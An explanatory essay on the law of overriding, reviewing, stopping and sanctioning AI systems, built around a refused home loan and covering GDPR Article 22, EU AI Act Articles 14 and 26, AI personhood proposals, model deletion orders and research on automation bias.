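# Human Override of AI Decisions and Legal Sanctions on AI Systems

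## What it means to override or sanction an AI system

The law has two main responses to a bad decision by an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A human can set the decision aside or halt the system, and a court or agency can later impose a burden, such as a fine, on someone responsible. European Union law has given people a right to human review of some automated decisions since 2018. US regulators have ordered companies to destroy trained models, and a few legal scholars propose putting AI systems themselves on trial. These measures burden different parties, including some people and companies that did nothing wrong.

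### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score home loan applications and refuses everyone below a cut-off. One applicant has a steady income and no debts, but the system attaches another person's unpaid bills to her file, so her score is too low.

An override is a human decision that replaces or contradicts an AI system's output in a particular case. For example, a loan officer might notice the mix-up before the letter goes out and grant the loan anyway. This changes only one result. The software keeps running with the same fault and may wrongly reject the next applicant with a common surname. An override also depends on the officer's willingness to disagree with the software. People tend to accept a machine's output even when the evidence or their own judgment contradicts it, which is known as automation bias.

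An applicant who has already been refused can ask the bank to look again. In human review, a person with authority to change an automated decision reconsiders it, usually at the request of the person affected. The reviewer may reach the same answer, so a right to review does not guarantee a different outcome. *The right to human decision*, a paper on governments' AI ethics guidelines, lists this right to contest a decision alongside a right to opt out of automated decision-making in favour of a human and a right to keep machines out of certain kinds of decision entirely. The African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United States and others have endorsed a right to human decision, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation makes a version of it binding law in the EU. The paper also warns that the line between a "human" and an "AI" decision is already unclear and will blur further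 as people and systems decide together.

Now suppose the bank discovers that the fault has spoiled hundreds of files. It can stop the system, which means halting it or cutting off access, temporarily or permanently, without destroying it. Staff then go back to deciding by hand, and applicants whose files were in order wait longer.

Stops seem to be rare in practice. For *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models independently code some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that the analysis retained. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases of physical harm mostly lacked the technical means to intervene. In cases of informational and economic harm, including biased risk scoring, someone usually had a practical way to intervene, but no one had clear legal authority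 to use it. The database probably misses systems that companies switch off quietly, so the true share of unstopped systems may be lower.

A sanction comes later. It is a burden, such as a fine, a ban or the destruction of property, that the law imposes in response to a wrong. If a regulator finds that the bank broke the law by running a system it had never checked, the regulator can fine the bank. The fine does not help the refused applicant unless someone also reverses the decision or orders compensation.

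This decision involves several parties. The company that built the system is its developer (the EU's AI Act says "provider"). The bank, which uses the system in its own work, is the deployer, and a bank that trains its own model is both. The applicant is the affected person, someone the system makes a decision about, and she may never touch the software. A user is a person or business that uses an AI system someone else controls, such as a customer who types questions into the bank's chatbot. "Owner" is a looser word for whoever controls a system and profits from it. It can mean the developer or the deployer, and the difference matters when a court has to decide which of them pays.

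### Who answers for the AI

A court cannot make an AI system itself pay or obey, because the system has no legal personhood, the status that allows humans and companies to hold legal rights and duties. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, find that the law treats AI systems as objects in every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter. When an object causes harm, the law normally holds a person responsible, such as the manufacturer of a defective product or the owner of a dog that bites. If no person is responsible, the law treats the event as an "act of God". Some scholars think that today's more autonomous and less predictable AI systems already cause harms for which the law has no suitable person to hold responsible.

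The Volkswagen emissions scandal illustrates the ordinary rule. The company programmed its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, but, as Perez points out, managers and engineers were behind the scheme, not the cars. Volkswagen paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, and a US court sentenced two people to 40 and 84 months in prison.

Courts sometimes hear cases that name a thing as the defendant, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828). Such a suit gives the court authority over who may possess the casks, which is useful when the owner is absent or unknown. Alexander and colleagues explain that it ascribes no responsibility to the wine. The ruling binds everyone with an interest in the goods, including people who took no part in the case. An order against a thing can therefore harm people whom nobody has accused of anything.

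Legislatures could change the legal status of AI systems, and they are moving in opposite directions. Argentina's government has sent its Congress a bill to create a "non-human corporation", run by AI agents or robots, that could sign contracts and hold assets without human shareholders. The bill would still require a human to be answerable for the company's debts, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). It had not passed by late September 2026, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported experts' warnings that it would turn the country into a laboratory of artificial impunity. In the United States, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, describe a plan to test a new legal form for AI agents under a regulator's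 supervision. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have instead banned AI personhood, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). In Kentucky, a state representative plans a bill to prevent anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. English law does not recognise AI as a legal person either, and the law firm Trowers & Hamlins noted in June 2026 that no proposal before Parliament would change that.

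Legal personhood for AI systems could shield the companies behind them from liability. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that most legal systems could grant AI systems personhood, that none must, and that all should refrain for now. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for an accident, and the car may own nothing. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank describes a further risk in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Because creating an AI entity costs almost nothing, an owner could split one business among many entities, each with too little money to pay for the harm it does. Many of them would also run on the same model, so a single defect could cause harm across all of them at once.

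### What there is to act on

An order to stop or destroy "an AI" has to name something that a person can switch off or erase. The core of a trained model is its weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model produces from a given input. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers usually load copies onto many servers at once and keep backups, and some publish the weights for anyone to download.

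Other companies then build on the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further for a narrower job such as scoring loans, or by training a new model on its answers. Both create a second set of weights, often held by someone other than the developer. Most customers never hold any weights. They send requests through their own accounts to a service that the developer hosts. Shutting down the service cuts off all its users but leaves the weights intact, so the developer can reopen it later. Closing a single account is the narrowest measure. It works only if the developer can tell who is behind the account, and it doesn't stop a user who has a copy of the weights.

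Deleting an AI model is harder to make permanent than crushing a dangerous car, because a model can exist in many copies. Erasing its files on one server leaves every other copy intact, and nobody can recall weights that a developer has published. Even if every copy disappeared, a developer that kept its training data and code could train a similar model, at a cost. For this reason, a model deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, typically covers both a trained model and whatever the company derived from it. Such an order most affects a company that obeys it, which loses its asset while anyone with an undeclared copy still has a working model. If the company keeps a sealed backup, the order in effect stops the model from being used but doesn't destroy it.

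AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement, make it harder to identify which system to override or sanction. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law's first problem after an AI causes harm will be to establish which AI did it. AIs have no bodies and can copy, split and merge, and what looks like a single agent is often several running instances based on more than one model. As a partial answer, Estonia has begun work on ID codes for agents that act on behalf of people or companies within set limits (Government of Estonia, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, 2026). The code, which CPO Magazine likens to a tracking number, would give the agent none of the rights of a person.

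Identifying an agent does not settle who can halt it. Its activity may be spread across a model, software tools, a cloud provider, a deployer and a user, and Perez stresses that stopping it at one of these points may leave it running elsewhere. Available measures include revoking the agent's identity and authorisations, removing its access to tools, and using controls built into the computing hardware. Different companies control these measures, and each has only part of the information.

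### Sanction, remedy and safety measure

Lawyers distinguish three purposes that an order can have. A sanction punishes a wrong, a remedy makes up for a loss or takes away a gain, and a safety measure prevents future harm. Volkswagen's $2.8 billion penalty was a sanction, and its settlement of about $10 billion with US customers was a remedy. The US Federal Aviation Administration's grounding of two Boeing 737 models in March 2019 was a safety measure. It required no finding of guilt, and it applied to airlines that had done nothing wrong.

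One order can serve all three purposes. If the loan system's developer trained it on financial records it had no right to use, an agency might order the developer to delete the model. That order would punish the developer, take away what it gained from the records and keep the faulty system from refusing anyone else. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has issued deletion orders against companies that misused data. The distinction between the purposes still matters because each requires a different justification. A punishment normally requires proof of wrongdoing. A remedy is proportionate to a loss or a gain, and the law sometimes requires one from a party that was not at fault, as with defective products. A safety measure requires evidence of danger and is justified only while the danger lasts.

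Legal writers usually give five aims for sanctions:

- Deterrence: the prospect of a fine gives the bank, and other banks, a reason to check their systems.
- Retribution: the wrongdoer gets the burden it deserves, whatever the effect on future conduct.
- Incapacitation: the bank loses the means of repeating the wrong, for instance its permission to automate lending.
- Rehabilitation: the regulator makes the bank change its habits, perhaps through audits and staff training.
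- Public condemnation: an official finding declares openly that the conduct was wrong.

Of the five, incapacitation carries over most easily to a machine, because a system that is switched off can no longer refuse loans. According to AI Frontiers, deterrence works on a company through its people, who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders. Scholars who want to punish AI directly have to address whether anything similar could work on an AI system.

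### Two ways to protect the innocent

An innocent party here means a developer, deployer or user who is harmed by a sanction without being at fault. Calls to protect innocent parties can mean two things.

The first is a shield from liability. Suppose the developer of the loan system tested it carefully and warned the bank in writing not to use it on incomplete files, and the bank ignored the warning. Few people would want the developer to pay. But whenever the law shields one party, another bears the loss. If the law also excuses the bank because it relied in good faith on a respectable product, the loss falls on the refused applicant, who is least to blame.

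The second is protection from the side effects of a sanction aimed at someone else. If a court orders the guilty developer to delete its model, a credit union that used the same model without complaint loses its system too. A shield from liability would not help the credit union, because no one has held it liable for anything. Safety measures can cause the same kind of damage. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and later restored access in stages.

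A rule can be fair to developers but disrupt users, or the reverse. Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm even if it wasn't careless, so it can hurt a blameless developer while customers keep using the model as before. A deletion order issued after proof of serious wrongdoing spares blameless developers but can leave thousands of users without the model.

### Five questions for every case

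Laws, orders and proposals as different as a right of appeal and a penalty that destroys software can be compared by asking the same five questions about each: who holds the power, what triggers it, what it acts on, who bears the burden, and whether anyone can undo it. The answers for the refused loan are as follows.

| Measure | Who holds the power | Trigger | What it acts on | Who bears the cost | Can anyone undo it? |
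|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Loan officer | Doubt about one score | One decision | Bank, in staff time and the risk of a bad loan | Yes, until the bank commits to the loan |
| Human review | Reviewer with authority to change the result | The applicant's request | One decision | Bank; the applicant waits | Usually, by a further complaint or a lawsuit |
| Stop | Bank, developer or, where the law allows, an agency | Signs of a fault that affects many files | The running system | Bank and everyone in the queue | Yes, by restarting the system |
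| Fine | Regulator or court | A finding that the bank broke the law | The bank's money | Bank, and perhaps its shareholders and customers | Yes, on appeal |
| Model deletion | Regulator or court | A finding that the developer broke the law | Weights and derived models | Developer and every business that relies on the model | Only if a copy survives or someone retrains the model |

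## A person's right to have a human decide: Article 22 of the GDPR

If the bank that refused the loan operates in the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives the applicant the right to ask for a person. Article 22 restricts decisions a machine makes about people without real human involvement. When it permits such a decision, the person affected can usually have a human reconsider it. The idea is forty years older than the regulation, which has applied since May 2018.

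### From French files to EU law

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* reported that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identification number. The outcry led to the law of 6 January 1978 on data processing, files and freedoms. Under that law, a court could not base any judgment of human conduct on an automated profile of the person. Public agencies and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. If an organisation used automated results against someone, that person could also find out and challenge the information and reasoning behind those results.

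The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended the "sole basis" rule to all member states but left out the special ban for courts. The rule covered decisions that had legal or other significant effects and rested solely on an automated evaluation of traits such as creditworthiness or work performance. The European Commission had explained in 1992 that a computer's output can look so objective that a human gives it too much weight and abdicates responsibility. Courts seldom applied the rule. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a credit score was not an automated decision if a person at the lender made the final decision.

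The GDPR replaced the directive and applies directly in every member state. Article 22 added explicit consent as a ground for automated decisions and named human intervention as a safeguard. A company that breaks Article 22 risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### What the article covers

A decision falls under Article 22 only if it rests "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned companies against adding a token human to escape the rule. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. For example, Article 22 applies to an automated loan refusal that a clerk merely forwards, but not to a refusal by a loan officer who studies the file and then agrees with the automated score.

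The decision must also have a legal effect, such as ending a state benefit, or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Personalised advertisements usually don't affect people significantly enough to qualify.

A machine may still decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the guidelines, "necessary" has a strict meaning. A bank that receives thousands of applications a day has a stronger case for necessity than one that receives a few dozen, which its staff could read. Consent must be freely given, so a bank that relies on it must offer applicants who refuse another way to apply. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records.

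A bank that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, state her point of view and contest the decision. If a national law authorises the automated decision instead, that law must provide suitable safeguards. The reviewer works for the bank, which must normally respond within a month and free of charge. Article 22 does not suspend the refusal during the review.

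Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that someone has to invoke. The wording, a "right not to be subject to" automated decisions, suggests that a bank may automate its decisions until an applicant objects. If Article 22 is a prohibition, the bank needs one of the exceptions from the first application, even if nobody complains. The data protection authorities interpreted it as a prohibition in 2018, and the Court of Justice of the EU agreed in 2023.

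### When a score is the decision

The 2023 judgment, case C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and erase what was wrong. SCHUFA provided the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score can itself be a decision under Article 22.

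The Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had reported that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank made a decision. The applicant could then demand an explanation only from the bank, which does not know how the agency calculated the score. The agency knows, but it would not owe the applicant the explanation required for automated decisions.

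Suppose an outside agency mixed up an applicant's file with someone else's when it scored her, and a bank employee signed the letter refusing her. Before 2023, the bank could argue that a human had made the decision, and the agency could argue that the bank had made it. Now, if the bank refuses nearly everyone who scores below the cut-off, the agency has made an automated decision about her. The agency needs an exception to justify that decision and must give her the safeguards that come with the exception.

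The court did not specify how much reliance counts as strong. If an agency sells the same score to a bank that follows it without question and a credit union that weighs it with other facts, Article 22 would cover only the score sold to the bank. The agency's duties therefore depend on how its customers behave, which it may be unable to observe. That could be unfair to an agency that has told every customer not to rely on the score alone.

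An applicant can't contest a score without knowing what went into it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that such a person can demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied, and that a copy of the formula is not enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

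### Humans who only confirm

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that humans had been involved in these decisions because specialists in Kraków had examined each case, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

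The appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications the specialists had or what they contributed beyond the software's findings, and the drivers had no chance to give their side before the decision. In related rulings, the court also applied Article 22 to other automated processes, including some that allocate rides and score drivers for likely fraud, because they affect what drivers earn.

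Dutch rulings do not bind courts in other countries, but any bank could have the same difficulty proving that a person made the decision. If a loan officer confirmed two hundred refusals a day on a screen that showed only a name and a score, the officer's initials in a log would prove very little. Better evidence would be records showing that officers opened the underlying files, heard from applicants and sometimes reversed the result. Automation bias can affect even conscientious reviewers, and Article 22 does not require a company to test whether its reviewers ever disagree with the system.

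### Contesting, opting out and excluding machines

Article 22 combines all three forms of the right to a human decision: excluding machines, opting out and contesting. It begins with a general prohibition on automated decisions, lifts it for people who consent, and lets many of the people subject to such decisions contest them.

Contesting is the cheapest option for the bank, because staff review only the files of people who object. It makes decisions more accurate when the person knows something the software does not. The refused applicant, for example, knows that the unpaid bills are someone else's. Contesting helps less when the file is correct and the applicant is hoping for a more lenient judge. The main drawback is that the affected person must notice the error, know about the right and act in time. People who struggle to read the letter, or who fear the agency that sent it, are less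 likely to complain, so errors against them are more likely to go uncorrected.

An opt-out does not require anyone to find an error or give a reason, so it suits people who object to software judging them at all. But the bank has to maintain a second procedure with trained staff, and applicants who choose it may wait longer. They may also do worse if loan officers are less consistent or more prejudiced than the software. If the officer sees the software's score in the file, the applicant has not really avoided being judged by software.

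Exclusion protects people who would never complain, and no company can pressure them into waiving it. It is also the most expensive option, because a human has to handle every case, and it applies even to people who would rather have a quick answer from an accurate machine.

Those who would bar machines from making serious decisions usually appeal to dignity. They argue that a person facing such a decision should be able to address someone who can understand her reasons and answer for the outcome. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue more specifically that in a democracy, those who judge others should themselves be liable to judgment, and a machine never is. This argument fits a criminal court well but a bank less well, since most borrowers never meet whoever reads their file. Dignity can also be a reason to let a machine decide,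 because a biased or careless official insults people too.

The blurred line between human and AI decisions weakens all of these rights. In July 2026 a British Upper Tribunal judge found that the Home Office had cited a policy document that appears never to have existed when it refused asylum to a woman who had fled forced child marriage. The judge thought an AI system had probably invented the reference. The Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works uses the case to argue that such decisions should never be left to AI. But if an official read and signed the refusal, the case also exposes a weakness in a right to a human decision, because a human formally made this one and did not catch the reference.

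### Lobel's case for a right to automation

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues that the law has its priorities backwards. Hundreds of bills and orders restrict AI or require a human to take part, she writes, but virtually none requires automation where machines do better. Article 22 is one of her examples of this one-sidedness. She wants people to be able to demand an AI system that outperforms humans, and she wants institutions to have a duty to use it. She also argues that the law should forbid human intervention in some circumstances.

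Lobel mainly objects that lawmakers judge AI by its failures without asking how well the humans it would replace perform. She would compare the two on their results, how many people each can serve, how well each can explain its decisions, how easily others can trace mistakes, how fast each improves and who is liable. Humans can't always explain their decisions either. A loan officer, for example, may not know why one applicant seemed less trustworthy than another. Lobel attributes the double standard partly to psychology, including a preference for the status quo and people's tendency to overrate their own performance.

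Aviation is her best example. Airliners may fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying, so the rules already keep pilots from flying by hand where the margin for error is smallest. She also defends the governor of California, who in 2023 and 2024 vetoed bills that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. On this view, a human who can override the truck may make the road more dangerous. In public administration, she favours clearing old criminal records automatically, which would spare people an application that many never make.

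Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks. She cites a US road safety agency's figure that human error accounts for 94% of serious crashes, but the agency cautions in its report against treating human error as the cause of those crashes. The error was the last failure in a chain of events that may also include a badly designed road. Under the autopilot rule, the pilot still stays in the cockpit and can take over in turbulence. Holding an altitude also has an agreed measure of success, whereas people disagree about what a fair loan or asylum decision would be, so they may disagree about whether a machine makes better ones.

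Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, accepts part of Lobel's point. People may have good reasons to insist on AI in health care, workplace safety or access to public benefits if it does better than humans, and they could base that claim on existing rights such as the right to the highest attainable standard of health. But he also gives a reason for what Lobel calls a double standard. AI systems can make catastrophic mistakes no human would make, and it can be hard to find anyone to hold responsible. We might therefore need stronger reasons to give a task to a machine than to a human.

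Lobel's argument is strongest against exclusion, the form of the right that gives up the better machine for everybody. Its strength against an opt-out depends on who bears the risk. A trucker who rejects safer automation endangers other drivers, while a loan applicant who asks for a human mostly puts her own application at risk. The argument is weakest against a right to contest. The refused applicant who proves that the bills belong to someone else makes the bank's decisions more accurate, which is what Lobel wants. Review would make them less accurate only if reviewers reversed more correct decisions than wrong ones, and a bank could check that from its records.

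### Where the law stands in 2026

Several legislatures have moved towards allowing automated decisions first and offering human review afterwards. The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from February 2026. A company can now make significant decisions by fully automated means on almost any lawful ground, and the old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. The company must still tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention. The Act treats a decision as automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify what that means. Applicants who complain have about the same protection as before, but the change matters more for those who don't, because a British bank no longer has to show that automation was necessary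 or that they agreed to it.

Colorado makes human review depend on cost. Its AI Act of 2024 called for human review, on appeal, of a harmful decision about a loan, a job or a home if this was technically feasible. SB 26-189, the state's 2026 law on automated decisions, provides for review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under that wording, a lender could argue that checking an individual file costs more than a small loan is worth. An applicant who did nothing wrong would then bear the consequences of the error. In the EU, a company can refuse a request as too burdensome only if the request is clearly unfounded or excessive.

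Austria has gone further than either in letting the state automate decisions, and it also gives people a stronger way to object. Until now, a human has had to approve every decision in an administrative procedure, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, the government's notes on the bill. The lower house voted to change this on 23 September 2026. The upper house approved the law on 8 October, as APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reported, and it takes effect once the government officially publishes it. The WKÖ (2026), Austria's chamber of commerce, expects it to speed up simple, standardised procedures that agencies handle in bulk. The responsible minister gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples.

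Under the new wording in the Austrian Parliament's *Textgegenüberstellung*, a side-by-side comparison of the old and new law, a ministry chooses by regulation which matters to automate, or the individual authority chooses if no ministry does so. The authority must test the system beforehand and keep checking it, and must be able to trace how it works and to intervene. Each decision must carry a notice that no human made it. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* that officials will check only samples of the decisions. He also points out that Germany allows full automation only where a statute permits it and the authority has no discretion, while Austria sets no such limit.

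Under the Austrian law, anyone who receives an automated decision can object within two weeks without giving reasons. The objection cancels the decision, and a human must make a new one. This is much stronger protection than Article 22, under which a refusal stands while the bank reviews it. However, someone who objects that a subsidy is too small goes without it until an official decides. The right to object does not cover automated penalty notices, for which the existing remedies remain. The government maintains in the Austrian Parliament's *Vorblatt und WFA* that the law satisfies Article 22, presumably through the exception for automated decisions authorised by national law.

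The authority can revoke or change an automated decision on its own initiative for two months. It must protect acquired rights as far as possible, but someone who has done nothing wrong can still lose a subsidy they have already received because the software made a mistake. Süleyman Zorba, a Green member of parliament, criticised this as bad for legal certainty, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). epicenter.works had warned before the vote that two weeks is a short time to spot a language model's errors. The group also objected that the law does not exclude asylum or social assistance from automation, and that the power to choose what to automate could extend to some 2,092 municipalities. Its objection to leaving that choice to regulations is persuasive, because the law's wording covers far more than fee notices, which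 are an easy case for automation.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new text would list the situations in which decisions may be fully automated, and would let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

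Member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, appear to have resisted the change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early Council compromise dropped it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* mentions no change to Article 22 among the position's main points. Negotiations on a final text can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position. The 2016 wording remains in force until the institutions agree.

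## An overseer's power to disregard or stop an AI: Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR lets a refused applicant ask for a person to intervene. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, equips that person by requiring developers to build high-risk systems that a human can understand, disregard and switch off. High-risk systems include those that score borrowers, rank job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices.

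### What the developer has to build

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must supply the system in a form that enables the deployer's overseers to do five things, so far as appropriate and proportionate:

- Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions. A loan officer might need to know that the software matches debts to applicants by surname.
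- Stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.
- Interpret the output correctly, for instance with a display of the factors that lowered a score.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The developer can build these measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. Article 14 doesn't require a human to approve every decision, and it doesn't define a safe state. For the loan system, a safe state might be one where unfinished applications wait for an officer instead of being automatically refused.

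Perez points out that the stop-button rule also leaves open who may stop the system, when they may do so, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. As an example of people failing to use a stop button, he describes an escalator accident at a station near Boston. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he died ten days later.

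Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each checker independently catches 40% of false matches, the two together catch 64%, but they catch fewer if the same high confidence score sways both. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. The waiver removes a protection in fields where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

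### What the deployer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the bank's duties. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system. If the bank has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, the bank must suspend use and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities. A bank that follows the governance rules of financial services law automatically meets its monitoring duty.

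So the developer has a duty to the bank to supply a system that a human can overrule, and the bank must make sure, for its applicants, that someone is able to overrule it. The loan officer has no personal duty under either article. A developer or deployer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

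Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in lending and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission had proposed linking the delay to the readiness of technical standards, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that legislators chose fixed dates. The regulation also clarifies the scope of a grace period for systems already on the market, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes. The Act generally applies to these systems only after a significant change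 in their design, so a bank that installs its loan software in November 2027 could run it for years without a stop button.

### Green's objection

In 2022 the American scholar Ben Green argued that laws of this kind rest on an untested assumption. For his paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. He also found that the presence of a human makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would shift the burden to institutions by requiring an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and win approval in a public review.

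Article 14 partly addresses this objection, since it mentions automation bias and requires that overseers actually be able to reverse the output. But it doesn't require anyone to show that overseers reverse the right decisions.

### When an override helps

Suppose the loan system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. An officer reviews them all and reverses 40 of the 100 wrong decisions, but also 45 of the 900 right ones. The bank ends up with 100 − 40 + 45 = 105 errors, five more than without the review.

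When each decision has only two possible answers, overriding reduces errors only if more than half of the reversals are right. The officer made 85 reversals, and 40 (47%) were right.

The same condition determines how good an overseer has to be. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of wrong decisions that the overseer reverses, and *f* the share of right decisions that she reverses. Overriding helps if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, so *c*/*f* must exceed (1 − *e*)/*e*. With an error rate of 10%, she must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. The officer reverses 40% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones, a ratio of eight, which is too low. If she caught 80 of the 100 errors, her ratio would be sixteen and the total number of wrong decisions would fall to 65.

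| | AI errors per 1,000 | Errors caught | Right decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer catches 40% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| Officer catches 80% | 100 | 80 | 45 | 65 |
| Officer catches 80%, better AI | 10 | 8 | about 50 | about 52 |

In the last row, the same skilled officer oversees a system that is wrong only 1% of the time, and she makes the results five times worse. She would need a ratio above 99 to make them better. As systems improve, a general power to override does more harm unless overseers use it more sparingly.

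Errors are rarely all equally bad, so a simple count can mislead. If the 40 errors she caught were unjust refusals and the 45 she caused were loans that defaulted, 40 families got a home they could afford and the bank paid for 45 bad loans. Someone who cares mainly about unjust refusals could reasonably prefer the officer who leaves 105 errors, though the bank probably would not.

### Clinicians and a fallible AI

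Counting errors in this way changes the reading of a widely cited experiment on automation bias, which otherwise looks like a failure of oversight. *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals examined 200 knee scans for a torn ligament. Each clinician read every scan twice, once alone and once with the AI's diagnosis and confidence level on the screen. The two readings were two weeks apart, in random order.

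With the AI's help, average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The 8,000 assisted readings still contained 290 errors. In 132 of these (45.5%), a clinician who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer when the AI was wrong. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias.

The percentage is high partly because so few errors were left. The published breakdown implies that the AI alone was wrong in about 91 of every 1,000 readings. Clinicians gave the right answer in about 61 of those 91 and a wrong answer in only about 6 readings where the AI was right, which left 36 errors. Clinicians and the AI together did better than either alone. Some of the 132 errors may also be ordinary inconsistency, since in about 60 readings clinicians changed from a wrong answer to the right one even though the AI was wrong.

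The study is less encouraging about awareness, the second item on Article 14's list. Before the test, the clinicians saw examples of the AI's mistakes and were told not to rely on it completely. Afterwards the researchers interviewed 20 of them, and none thought the AI had misled them. An overseer may therefore have automation bias even if she believes she does not.

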